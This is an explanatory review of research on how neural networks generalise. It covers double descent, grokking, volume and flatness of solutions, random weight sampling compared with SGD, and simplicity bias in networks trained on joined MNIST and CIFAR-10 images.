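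The third way to reach the threshold is to change the number of examples. If a network fits its training set easily, adding examples can bring it back to the point where it only just fits. Nakkiran and colleagues found that, at some widths, a CNN trained on four times as many CIFAR-10 images was no more accurate. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) analyses the linear case. By the formula above, a model with 100 weights has an added error of 1.0σ² with 50 examples and 10σ² with 90.

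### Label noise, weight decay and early stopping

If both labels in the example with two weights had been correct, the exact fit would have been perfect. Label noise has a similar effect on networks. When Nakkiran's group trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, the test error levelled off around the threshold. A peak developed as they added label noise. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports the same effect and concludes that a peak at the threshold is not universal in deep learning. In *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026), removing the label noise also removed the double descent over training time.

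A peak can appear without added noise, however. Nakkiran and colleagues saw one for ResNets and CNNs on CIFAR-100 with the original labels. In linear models, any part of the true pattern that the model can't represent acts like noise, and they suspect the same happens in deep networks. Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, found a very small peak for one-layer networks trained on 4,000 MNIST images. They attribute it to labelling errors in MNIST. But at the error rate Northcutt's group found in the test set, only about six of the 4,000 labels would be wrong, so a pattern the network can't represent seems at least as likely a cause.

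Weight decay can reduce the peak by penalising the large weights that an exact fit needs near the threshold. In the two-weight example, adding 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights to the squared error changes the solution from (1, 2) to about (1.04, 0.14). This changes the prediction for the new input from −1 to 0.90. Belkin's group suggests that statisticians may have overlooked double descent for so long partly because they almost always used some form of regularisation with flexible models. Too little weight decay leaves the peak in place, and Nakkiran's group still saw peaks in some networks trained with regularisation.

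Early stopping ends training before the network has fitted most of the wrong labels. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), summarising the deep-network experiments, notes that early stopping makes double descent less pronounced. The full peak in test error therefore appears mainly when researchers train networks of an unfavourable size on noisy labels for much longer than they would in practice.

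### Translation and language models

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested transformers, the networks behind today's language models, on translation from German to English and from English to French. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token. Perplexity peaked at a medium model size, even without added noise. At some model sizes, a transformer trained on 18,000 German–English sentence pairs did worse than one of the same size trained on 4,000, because the larger training set had moved the peak towards that size.

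Large language models seem to behave differently from small image classifiers. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, possibly because of early stopping and SGD. The studies it cites are from 2020 and 2022, so they are not direct evidence about current models.

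Another likely reason is that large language models don't reach the threshold. The translation models trained for 80,000 steps on at most 200,000 sentence pairs, so they saw each pair many times. Large language models usually see each text far fewer times and don't fit their training data completely. Making one larger could then improve it steadily, as on the first descent, but that improvement wouldn't be evidence for or against a second descent.

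### One network or an average of many

If the peak comes from using one poor exact fit, averaging many fits should reduce it. Nakkiran's group found that ensembles helped considerably near the threshold, and Wilson and Izmailov (2020) observed that averaging can remove the peak. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) examined how much of the peak comes from relying on a single trained network.

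One study compared ordinary training with Bayesian prediction. The Bayesian method starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights before any data are used. Multiplying each setting's prior probability by the probability that the network with those weights assigns to the training labels, then rescaling so that the total is one, gives the posterior. The Bayes predictor averages the predictions of the networks with every setting of the weights, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

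Nobody can compute this average exactly for a CNN. Cheng and Spiegel approximated it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds a pull towards the prior and some random noise to each SGD step:

new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the loss − gradient of ln(prior)/n) + √(2η/n) × noise.

Here η is the step size, n is the number of training examples, and the noise comes from a standard normal distribution. The noise keeps the weights from settling. Under certain conditions, the share of time they spend in a region approaches that region's posterior probability as the run gets longer. SGLD still follows the gradient, unlike methods that draw whole networks at random.

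The networks were five-layer CNNs, with k, 2k, 4k and 8k filters in the first four layers followed by an output layer, trained on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. For each width k, Cheng and Spiegel trained eight networks with SGD, using different seeds and no weight decay, and ran SGLD eight times. Every run took 200,000 steps. They discarded the first half of each SGLD run and then recorded its predictions every 10,000 steps, so the ensemble for each width averaged 80 sets of predictions.

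With 20 per cent of the labels replaced by random ones, the test loss of the single networks peaked near the threshold. The loss of the ensemble had no pronounced peak. The pair then replaced all the labels, in the test set as well, and at width 14 the average loss was 8.659 for the single networks and 2.303 for the ensemble. (These losses are in nats, the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms.)

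The ensemble's loss equals that of a uniform guess, −ln(1/10) ≈ 2.303. No predictor can do better on average when the labels are random, so the ensemble reaches the best possible loss by giving all ten classes nearly equal probability.

The single networks did much worse than guessing because they were confident. A loss of 8.659 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 5,800 for the correct label. Suppose a network gives one class a probability of 0.9991 and each of the other nine 0.0001, and is right for one label in ten. Its loss is almost zero when it is right and −ln 0.0001 = 9.21 when it is wrong, so the average is about 8.3. Its accuracy would still be 10 per cent, the same as for a uniform guess, so the problem wouldn't be visible in the classification error.

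Cheng and Spiegel used random labels because of a theorem in their paper. It puts an upper limit on how far a trained network's loss exceeds the best achievable, as the sum of four terms:

- a term for the difference between the true distribution of labels and the closest one the network can represent;
- the unavoidable cost of not knowing the right weights in advance, which can't shrink when the set of possible networks grows;
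- the cost of using one particular prior;
- the extra cost of using the trained network instead of the Bayes predictor.

With random labels, the first term is zero, because a network whose output layer is all zeros gives exactly the right probabilities. The peak still appeared, so that kind of mismatch can't be its only cause. Cheng and Spiegel argue that the last term contributes much of the peak.

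The evidence for this is suggestive but indirect. The SGLD ensemble differs from a single SGD network in how its networks are produced as well as in averaging, and an ensemble could also score 2.303 if noise kept its members from fitting the random labels. In a separate experiment, the pair averaged ordinary SGD networks. With 20 per cent random labels, the peak in classification error disappeared for ensembles of 32 or more networks. With all labels random, averaging 16 networks reduced the peak in the loss but did not remove it. Averaging therefore explains part of the difference, but these networks used a different form of normalisation, so the results cannot be compared exactly with those from SGLD.

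The SGLD runs may also be a poor approximation to the posterior. Cheng and Spiegel repeated some of them with twice as many steps, and others with twice as many steps of half the size. The ensemble's loss changed by at most 0.019 nats. However, with 20 per cent random labels, between 6.5 and 11.7 per cent of the predicted probability moved from one class to another on average, so the predictions had not fully settled. With all labels random, the shift was under 2 per cent at widths 10, 20 and 128, but they did not check width 14. They say these checks do not establish convergence. Without convergence, the gap of 6.356 nats is a difference between the results of two procedures, and the theorem doesn't turn it into a lower limit on the fourth term.

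The pattern extends to random forests. Cheng and Spiegel trained them on 10,000 MNIST images, as Belkin's group had done, and again found a peak in the loss. An ensemble of trees sampled by a Bayesian method had a much lower loss near the threshold.

### Representation and readout

Another way to locate the peak is to examine the representation separately from the last layer, or readout, which turns it into logits. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, compared the readout with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new image the most common label among the k training images with the most similar representations. If the network gets an image wrong, either the nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong too or the two disagree. Therefore

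network's error ≤ nearest-neighbour error + share of images on which the two disagree.

The group trained ResNet-18s of increasing width on CIFAR-10 with 0, 10 and 20 per cent label noise, using three seeds. The nearest-neighbour error fell steadily with width at every noise level, while the disagreement between the readout and the nearest-neighbour classifier peaked near the threshold. The rise in the network's error must therefore come from images on which the two disagree. But the nearest-neighbour classifier's majority vote can cancel out scattered wrong labels, so it may do well even if noise has made the representation somewhat worse.

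Umar's group had come to a different conclusion, that the representations themselves have a double descent. They trained networks that differed only in their seeds, found each test image's nearest neighbour in one network's hidden layer, and checked how near the same two images were in another's. Neighbours matched less well across networks close to the interpolation threshold, but matched well again in wide networks. This held for both MLPs on MNIST and CNNs on CIFAR-10.

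The two findings can both be true. Near the threshold, two networks might each place a frog next to other frogs, but next to different ones. The nearest-neighbour classifier would then classify the frog correctly in both, while Umar's measure would show disagreement. Umar and colleagues also found that the hidden layers of very wide networks agreed at every noise level, but the logits differed when there was label noise. This fits the idea that label noise harms the readout most.

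Chou's group studied the same split over training time. At intervals, they froze the representation and trained a new, regularised readout on it. In their example with label noise, this readout was more accurate than the network's own, so the network was not making full use of its representation. But while the test accuracy was falling, the new readout stopped improving and the classes became harder to separate, so the representation had deteriorated too.

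### Delayed generalisation on MNIST

Some networks fit their training set early and generalise only much later. Power and colleagues reported this in 2022 for small networks that learned arithmetic tasks, and called it grokking. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it on MNIST by using only 1,000 training images and multiplying all the initial weights by a constant, both unusual choices. *Grokfast* (2024) repeats the experiment with a factor of 8 and 100,000 training steps. The network was a three-layer MLP with 200 units per hidden layer, trained with squared error and a version of weight decay.

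Liu and colleagues explain the delay by the norm of the weights. For each norm, they searched for the weights with the lowest training loss. The training loss was near zero for every norm above a certain value, but the test loss was lowest around a critical norm w_c and higher on both sides. A network that starts with a large norm w_0 soon finds an exact fit nearby. The gradient of the training loss is then almost zero, and weight decay of strength γ slowly shrinks the weights:

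w(t) = w_0 × exp(−γt).

The weight norm falls from its initial value w_0 to the critical value w_c at time t = ln(w_0/w_c)/γ, where γ is the strength of weight decay. This time is 0.69/γ if the norm starts at twice the critical value, and ten times weaker weight decay makes the delay ten times longer. In a small artificial task, the time to fit the training set did not depend on γ, and the time to generalise was inversely proportional to it, as the formula predicts. Liu's group also cites a finding by Ng and Ma that double descent can turn back into an ordinary U-shaped curve when one plots the error against the norm instead of the number of parameters.

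The delay on MNIST occurs only under these special conditions. With the standard initial weights, the network generalised without delay, and adding training images shortened or removed the delay even when the weights were large. *A rationale from frequency perspective for grokking in training neural network* (2024) also reports grokking with enlarged initial weights but not with the default ones. That comparison is weaker because the run with default weights also used a different optimiser. Chou and colleagues removed both unusual choices, and the delay disappeared.

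The networks that grokked MNIST also never classified its images well. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), which describes an earlier version of the setup, counts a run as successful at 60 per cent accuracy, rather than the 95 per cent used for arithmetic tasks. In Chou's repeat, final test accuracy was about 80 per cent. The group compares this with nearly 98 per cent for a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, but the comparison is fair only if that model was also trained on only 1,000 images.

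Chou and colleagues call the MNIST case of grokking spurious. A new readout trained on the network's representation became less accurate before the network began to generalise, so early training was damaging the representation. But in arithmetic tasks, the representation improved gradually from the start, well before the test accuracy jumped. Liu and colleagues also call inducing grokking with large initial weights "a bit artificial", so the two groups disagree less than the word "spurious" suggests.

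The same method produced less pronounced delays in generalisation on other data. A text classifier trained on 1,000 film reviews, with initial weights six times the usual size, fitted its training set within about 100 steps but began to generalise only after about 1,000. A network that predicts a property of molecules behaved similarly with initial weights three times the usual size. Neither network showed a delay with standard weights. Kubo and colleagues cite other groups' reports of grokking in CNNs, ResNets and the pre-training of large language models, so grokking may not require enlarged weights and a tiny training set.

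Arithmetic networks grok with standard initial weights, which Liu and colleagues attribute to representation mattering more in arithmetic than in digit classification. A network can classify most digits even if it represents them poorly, but with a poor representation of numbers it does no better than chance on sums it hasn't seen. An arithmetic network's weights grow well beyond their initial size while it memorises the training sums, then shrink when it generalises. When Liu and colleagues held the weight norm at a small fixed value throughout training, the delay before generalisation almost disappeared in the addition task too.

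## Choosing network weights at random instead of training them

Some weight settings fit the training images but misclassify most new ones, and SGD rarely finds them. SGD may be biased towards settings that generalise, or the bad settings may be so rare that almost any method of fitting the data would miss them.

The volume hypothesis is the claim that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well have a much larger volume than those that don't. The volume of a set of weight settings is the probability of landing in that set when every weight is drawn at random from a fixed distribution, for example uniformly between −1 and 1.

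Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) made an early argument for this in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*. They trained a VGG network with 11 gradient methods and two methods that don't use gradients, and with all 13 it generalised far better than a linear model. But optimisers that improve a network step by step could share a bias. Guess-and-check avoids these steps by drawing whole networks at random and keeping only those that classify every training image correctly. In the terms of the double-descent experiments, each network it keeps is one draw from a posterior, without the averaging of an ensemble.

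### The cost of guessing

If a random network picked one of ten classes independently and uniformly for each of 30 images, the probability that it would get them all right would be one in 10^30. A computer that tested a billion such networks per second would take about 30 trillion years on average to find one that did. With two classes and 32 images, the probability is about one in 4.3 billion, so finding such a network by guessing is feasible. Guess-and-check experiments on images have therefore used two classes and a few dozen images at most.

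Even with random weights, a real network tends to classify two similar 7s the same way, so its outputs for different images aren't independent. This makes it more likely to fit an easy training set than the formula suggests. The same tendency could also explain why a randomly drawn network might generalise.

### Random networks favour simple functions

A simple example is a single unit that multiplies two inputs by weights w_1 and w_2, adds the products, and answers A if the sum is positive and B otherwise. For the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the sums are w_1, w_2 and w_1 + w_2. If the weights are drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, the unit labels all three inputs A with probability 1/4 and all three B with probability 1/4. Four of the other six possible labellings have probability 1/8 each. The remaining two give (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same label and (1, 1) the other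 label. They never occur, because two weights with the same sign can't have a sum with the opposite sign.

If the first two inputs are training examples labelled A, every guess that fits them also labels the third input A, whereas a labelling drawn uniformly from the eight would do so only half the time. If A is the correct label for the third input, guess-and-check generalises perfectly here.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reviews evidence that larger networks have a similar bias. Pérez and colleagues (2019) found that random weights are many orders of magnitude more likely to produce some functions than others, and that a function's probability falls roughly exponentially with its complexity. Mingard and colleagues (2025) weakened this bias by changing how they drew the weights, and generalisation got worse.

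Berchenko (2024) and Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) turned the bias into an argument about generalisation by counting guesses. Suppose a random draw labels every possible image correctly with probability p, so that such a network turns up after 1/p draws on average. A network with an error rate above ε passes a check on n independently drawn training images with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. The chance that one of these passes before a perfect network turns up is therefore at most

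(1 − ε)^n / p.

For p = 10^−12, n = 1,000 and ε = 0.04, this is about two in a million. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, so a huge network can generalise as long as p isn't too small. But nobody knows p for photographs, and it is zero if no weight setting labels all of them correctly.

Pakman and colleagues therefore regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of the bias towards simple functions, not as a separate explanation. Random networks can generalise well only if the true labels follow a rule that such networks are likely to produce.

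### Two digits and sixteen images

Chiang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* that guess-and-check networks were about as accurate as networks trained with SGD. They used LeNet, a small CNN with more than 10,000 weights, on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with between 2 and 32 training images. The architecture doesn't guarantee good results, because the same network can fit the training images and still get all 10,000 test images wrong, as Chiang, Ni and colleagues note in the talk *Loss landscape is all you need*.

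The equality holds only between networks with similar training loss, which the group measured after scaling each layer's weights to a standard size. Without this step, the loss would mean little, because scaling up the weights of a network that already classifies every training image correctly lowers its loss without changing how it classifies any image. In the talk, Chiang and colleagues say that SGD would do much better if networks weren't grouped by loss, because most guessed networks have a high loss. They also found that guessed networks with lower loss generalised better. Since SGD lowers the loss, comparing networks at equal loss leaves out part of its contribution.

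For larger training sets and more classes, the group switched to searches that make small changes to a network and keep the changes that improve it. The resulting networks also generalised about as well as those trained with SGD. The group acknowledges that these searches don't directly test the volume hypothesis, since they don't sample weight settings in proportion to their volume.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the initial weights had worsened SGD's results. Chiang's group had initialised LeNet with weights between −1 and 1, which produce large logits. With two classes, if the correct class's logit is 10 higher than the other, the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit has a magnitude of only about 0.00005. SGD therefore almost stops changing the weights once the training images are classified correctly, even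 if they are very close to the decision boundary.

Peleg and Hein used two methods, SGD and guess-and-check, and collected 2,000 LeNets from each that fitted 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With weights between −1 and 1, average test accuracy was 83.6 per cent for SGD and 82.8 per cent for guess-and-check. SGD reached 96.3 per cent with the standard initial weights, which are smaller in layers with many inputs. Guess-and-check didn't improve with them, because making a layer's weights smaller rescales the logits but doesn't change which one is highest.

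The pair also trained networks found by guess-and-check further. Nearly all became more accurate, even though they already fitted the training images. In another check, the pair stopped properly initialised SGD after one epoch, when its losses were similar to those of guessed networks. At equal loss, the SGD networks were still more accurate.

Both sides are partly right on this task. A typical network that fits 16 digits has an error of about 17 per cent, far better than a coin toss, even though it was found without gradients. SGD finds networks with an error of about 4 per cent, which is unusually low for networks that fit those digits.

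Peleg and Hein compared networks of different widths and depths. For each size, they collected 100 networks that fitted the training images, and they repeated this with four sets of images. Wider LeNets, MLPs and small ResNets were more accurate when trained with SGD, but guess-and-check's accuracy and its chance of fitting the data stayed about the same. Extra layers made guess-and-check less accurate, and they either didn't help SGD or made it less accurate too. Peleg and Hein attribute the gain from width to SGD and the loss from depth to the architecture, but they don't claim that depth hurts when there are more data.

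Chiang's group had reported that guessed networks improve with width. According to Peleg and Hein, that result depends on how one scales the loss, because dividing by the size of the weights doesn't make networks of different widths comparable. They instead divided by how fast the output can change when the pixels change, which relates the loss to an image's distance from the decision boundary. At equal loss on this scale, wider guessed networks were less accurate. Average accuracy over all guessed networks that fit the training data, which needs no scaling, hardly changed with width.

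### Estimating volumes with a random walk

To study larger training sets, researchers used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from physics that estimates how many states of a system have a given energy, even when some energies are many orders of magnitude rarer than others. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) applied it to a small MLP that classified points on a spiral. Among weight settings with no training errors, those that filled the largest volume of weight space had very high test accuracy.

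*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to four tasks, using a related method based on molecular simulation. At low training loss, the most common kinds of network generally did better on test data than networks trained with SGD. The version published in 2026 adds that the advantage was greater in narrower networks. The training sets were larger than in guess-and-check experiments but still small, with 250 images for MNIST and 2,500 for CIFAR-10, and the MNIST network had only 362 weights.

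*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on delayed generalisation, reports an even larger advantage for the common networks. The researchers also built an optimiser from the random-walk method, which removed the delay and reached weights that generalised despite a large norm. This counts against the view that a network must shrink its weights to a critical norm before it can generalise.

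Pakman and colleagues suspected that training set size explained why Peleg and Hein's results conflicted with those of Yang's group. They used 30, 300 and 600 training images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, divided equally among all ten classes. Every weight was either +1 or −1. Their base network had six filters, a hidden layer of 64 units and 75,958 weights. A deeper version had a second convolutional layer, and a wider one had 128 hidden units and 151,862 weights.

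The base network has 2^75,958 possible weight settings. Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings that classify A training images and Q test images correctly. The algorithm estimates g by walking from network to network:

1. Set the estimate of g to 1 for every pair (A, Q), and start from some network.
2. Flip the signs of a few randomly chosen weights, typically three to nine, and count the new network's correct answers, A′ and Q′.
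3. Move to the new network with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise keep the old network.
4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current network's pair by a factor f, which starts at e ≈ 2.718, and record a visit to that pair.
5. Once the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, clear the visit counts and replace f by its square root. Stop when the logarithm of f is at most 2^−17.

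Suppose one pair has 1,000 times as many networks as a neighbouring pair. A walk that accepted every move would spend 1,000 times as long in the larger pair. With the correct values of g, step 3 accepts every move from the larger pair to the smaller one but only one in 1,000 moves back, so the walk spends equal time in both. Step 4 finds these values by trial and error. A pair that gets too many visits gets a higher estimate, which makes further visits less likely, and the visits even out when the estimates are proportional to the true numbers of networks. Reducing f then makes the corrections finer.

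Pakman and colleagues limited the walk to networks with at most five training errors and to a band of test accuracy ten percentage points wide. Several walks covered overlapping parts of the band and sometimes exchanged networks. The longest run took 645 hours and 969 million steps per walk, and every step required classifying the whole training and test sets.

For networks with no training errors, g has a steep peak at one test accuracy. Guess-and-check would almost certainly end close to that peak, so its position gives the accuracy of random sampling without anyone having to wait for a lucky guess. The group compared it with gradient training adapted to weights of ±1. Each cell gives the test accuracy in per cent for random sampling, then for SGD:

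| Training set | Base network | Deeper network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 images | 28.5 / 55.9 | 29.5 / 46.2 | 30.9 / 58.0 |
| MNIST, 300 images | 66.6 / 78.3 | 70.5 / 77.0 | 68.7 / 83.6 |
| MNIST, 600 images | 75.0 / 81.7 | 72.9 / 80.0 | 77.1 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 images | 31.7 / 56.3 | 32.4 / 49.9 | 33.4 / 59.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 images | 62.1 / 69.4 | 61.5 / 67.6 | 62.0 / 76.9 |
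| Fashion-MNIST, 600 images | 67.3 / 75.7 | 65.6 / 72.4 | 68.1 / 79.8 |

SGD's lead was 17 to 27 points with 30 training images, 6 to 15 with 300 and 7 to 12 with 600. Most of the decline came between 30 and 300 images. From 300 to 600, the lead grew in three of the six cases, but by at most 1.1 points, which is small compared with the variation between SGD runs. The peak of g also became narrower as the training set grew, so networks that fit more images differ less in test accuracy.

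Pakman and colleagues conclude that SGD matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. However, random sampling never became as accurate as SGD. Even with 600 images, it was less accurate than SGD with 300 in all six comparisons.

A lead in percentage points also tends to shrink as both accuracies rise, so it helps to compare the ratio of the error rates. On MNIST, gradient descent on the whole training set at once beat SGD in every comparison, and the ratio of random sampling's error to that of gradient descent rose with the number of images for all three networks. With 30 images, the base network's error was 71.5 per cent with random sampling and 41.3 per cent with gradient descent, a ratio of 1.7. With 600 images, the errors were 25.0 and 11.5 per cent, a ratio of 2.2. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell for all three networks. The claim that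 gradient training loses its advantage therefore depends partly on whether one measures the advantage in percentage points or as a ratio of errors.

The amount of data alone can't explain why the earlier experiments disagree, either. Yang's group used fewer MNIST images than Pakman's two larger sets, yet generally found that common networks did better than trained ones. Their 362-weight network is about 200 times smaller than Pakman's base network and has ordinary weights. Yang's group found a larger advantage in narrow networks, so size could explain some of the disagreement.

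Restricting the weights to ±1 makes them countable but removes differences in the size of the initial weights, which mattered in Peleg and Hein's experiments. Gradient training also needs a special method for such networks, so its lead could be different with ordinary weights. The 600 images used are 1 per cent of the MNIST training set, and nobody has measured whether the lead disappears, levels off or grows between 600 and 60,000 images. The experiment also doesn't cover colour photographs, deep ResNets or wrong labels. All three networks have far more weights than they need to fit 600 images, so the results don't cover the interpolation threshold either.

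### What can be proved about width and depth

Random sampling was slightly more accurate for wider networks in five of Pakman's six comparisons, but not in Peleg and Hein's. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler problem in which they could prove the effect of width and depth.

The problem is to recover a hidden matrix from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. In the group's experiments, the matrix has 25 entries and there are 15 measurements, so infinitely many matrices fit. What makes recovery possible is that the hidden matrix has low rank. In a matrix of rank one, for example, every row is a multiple of the same row. The model writes its estimate as a product of d weight matrices,

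W = W_d × … × W_2 × W_1,

which is a linear network with d layers. Its width k is the size of the inner matrices. The test error is the error on weighted sums that the training measurements leave undetermined.

Their first theorem is that guess-and-check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the data. In a very wide network, the entries of the product behave like independent normal random variables. Suppose the measurements reveal the first entry and the task is to predict the second. Guess-and-check keeps the matrices whose first entry is right, but their second entries are as random as before. For normally distributed weights, the benefit from the training data shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k.

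Gradient descent doesn't have this problem. An earlier theorem guarantees that two-layer linear networks trained this way from very small weights reach a low test error at any width, if the measurements are suitable. Alexander and colleagues call their result the first formal proof that guess-and-check can be worse than gradient descent.

Depth has the opposite effect. A random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and multiplying many matrices compounds the differences. If every layer stretched one direction 1.5 times as much as the next, ten layers would stretch it about 58 times as much. The product of many random matrices is therefore close to rank one. If the hidden matrix also has rank one, the probability that guess-and-check fits the measurements and still generalises badly falls at least as fast as 1/d. This theorem assumes linear layers, with weights rescaled so that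 the product keeps a fixed size.

Guess-and-check succeeds here because random deep products happen to resemble the hidden matrix, and the theorem doesn't cover hidden matrices of higher rank. The theorem on width allows nonlinear activation functions only if reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. This excludes the usual function, which outputs zero for negative sums. Alexander and colleagues tried to include it in their experiments, but guess-and-check needed too many draws. The theorems therefore don't settle the disagreement about image classifiers, but they show that any general answer must depend on the network's shape.

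### Flat and sharp solutions

Guess-and-check depends on the total volume of solutions with a given test accuracy. Researchers have also measured the volume around a single solution. A minimum is a weight setting from which no small change lowers the training loss. It is flat if the loss stays low when the weights move some distance away, and sharp if the loss rises quickly.

Small differences in flatness correspond to enormous differences in volume. The small MLP described at the start has 203,530 weights. If one of its minima extends 1 per cent further than another in every direction, the flatter one's volume is 1.01^203,530 (about 10^880) times larger. A method that found minima in proportion to their volume would almost never find the sharper one.

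*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) also summarises reasons to expect flat minima to generalise. Rounding the weights at a flat minimum raises the loss only slightly, so a shorter description can specify the network. If changing the weights shifts the boundaries between classes without misclassifying any training image, the training images can't lie very close to those boundaries.

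The evidence that flatness predicts test error is mixed. In experiments on shallow and deep networks, *Entropic gradient descent algorithms and wide flat minima* (2020) found that a measure of the volume near a solution predicted generalisation well. Peleg and Hein list *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, by Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2020), among the studies that connect flatness to generalisation. But Fan and colleagues cite work by Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) in which flatter networks sometimes generalised worse. Even a reliable correlation wouldn't show that flatness causes good generalisation.

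Dinh and colleagues raised a further objection in 2017, that changing a network's weights can change its flatness without changing what it computes. For example, a network with one hidden unit and two weights, both equal to 1, turns a positive input x into the output x. Changing the weights to 100 and 0.01 leaves the output the same, but adding 0.1 to the second weight now changes the output to 11x instead of 1.1x, so the network looks far sharper. Researchers can reduce the problem by changing each weight in proportion to the size of the weights around it. A 10 per cent increase in the second weight gives 1.1x in both networks.

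Fan and colleagues used a correction of this kind to compare minima found with different amounts of data. They moved each trained network's weights in 500 random directions and recorded the distance r at which the training loss passed 0.1. For a network with n weights, the volume is proportional to the average of r^n. The estimate is crude because n is so large that the average depends almost entirely on the longest distance. They argue that the differences between minima are larger than the errors.

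One MLP was trained on 60 MNIST images and another on all 60,000, and the volume of each network's minimum was measured using the loss on the 60 images, which both networks fitted. The minimum from the small training set was much flatter, but that network's test accuracy was about 68 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for the network trained on the full set. A CNN on CIFAR-10 reached 23 per cent with 50 training images and 76 per cent with 50,000, and again the more accurate network was at the sharper minimum.

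This counts against flatness as a general predictor of test error but is consistent with the volume hypothesis. Some of the weights that fit 60 images also classify 98 per cent of digits correctly, but they take up so little volume that training on 60 images doesn't find them. Adding training images shrinks the volume around every minimum, fastest around those that generalise badly. For the MLP on MNIST, the longest distance was roughly proportional to D^−0.18, where D is the number of training images, so with 1,000 times as much data it was 28 per cent as long.

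Most sharp minima still generalise poorly. Huang's group trained networks on extra, wrongly labelled images to find weights that fitted the original training set but did badly on test images, and the volumes around these weights were much smaller than usual. Fan and colleagues found the same on MNIST and, with a few exceptions, on CIFAR-10. When they kept the training set fixed and changed the batch size, or used an optimiser designed to find flat minima, flatter solutions tended to have higher test accuracy. Flatness can therefore help compare networks trained on the same images, even though it ranks them wrongly when the amount of data differs.

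The volume around a solution also gives the wrong ranking of networks from different points in a single training run on arithmetic problems. Fan and colleagues trained an MLP on a third of all sums modulo 97. Between epochs 500 and 5,000, the training loss barely changed and test accuracy rose sharply, but the volume steadily shrank.

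## Training on images with two valid cues

Two networks can fit the same training images, reach the same test accuracy and still classify by different rules. Suppose every cow in a photo collection stands on grass and every camel on sand. A network could learn to tell the photos apart by the animal or by the ground. If the test photos come from the same collection, both rules work equally well, so test accuracy can't show which one the network learned.

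To find out which cue a classifier relies on, researchers train it on images with two cues that both predict the label. They then test it on images where the cues conflict or one is uninformative, and check which cue the predictions follow. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) puts more weight on images with conflicting cues than on matched ones for this reason.

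### A digit above a photograph

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, joined MNIST digits to CIFAR-10 photographs. Every image in one class has a 0 above an automobile, and every image in the other has a 1 above a truck. The training set has 50,000 of these images and the test set has 10,000.

Either half is enough to predict the label well. A GoogLeNet, an early version of Inception, was 95.4 per cent accurate using only the automobiles and trucks.

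The group trained four kinds of CNN on the joined images, and all of them classified almost every ordinary test image correctly. They then shuffled the digits among the test images and left the photographs in place, so that a 0 was as likely to be above a truck as above an automobile. A network that used only the digits would now do no better than chance, while one that used only the vehicles would do as well as before. In a second test, they shuffled the photographs and left the digits in place.

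The scores below are AUCs, not accuracies. An AUC measures how well a network's outputs rank images of one class above those of the other. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.5.

| Network | Ordinary test images | Photographs shuffled | Digits shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| GoogLeNet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| ResNet50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
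| DenseNet121 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

All four networks used the digits and ignored the photographs. The result was the same with the digits 1 and 4, and with photographs of airplanes and ships. Shuffling the photographs barely changed the logits, so the networks were about as confident when the cues disagreed (a 0 above a truck) as when they agreed (a 0 above an automobile).

Shah and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules even when more complex ones would also fit the data. Networks with random weights also tend to compute simple functions, but the term here refers to the rules that SGD learns.

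### What makes a cue simple

Most people would find it simpler to tell a 0 from a 1 than a car from a truck. For artificial data, Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity formally, by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify perfectly with that feature alone. A single threshold is enough when one class has positive values and the other negative ones, but four are needed when the classes alternate in five bands along the line.

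A network with 2,000 hidden units, trained on one simple feature and 249 more complex ones, used only the simple feature. When the simple feature was removed, networks reached 100 per cent accuracy with the complex ones, so these were not too hard to learn.

The group also proved a result of this kind for networks with one hidden layer. In the proof, the label y is +1 or −1, and the first feature equals y. The second feature is 0 when y is −1, and +1 or −1 with equal probability when y is +1, so it also determines the label. The remaining inputs are noise. After a few large training steps, the weights on the first feature exceed those on the second by a factor that grows roughly as the square root of the number of inputs.

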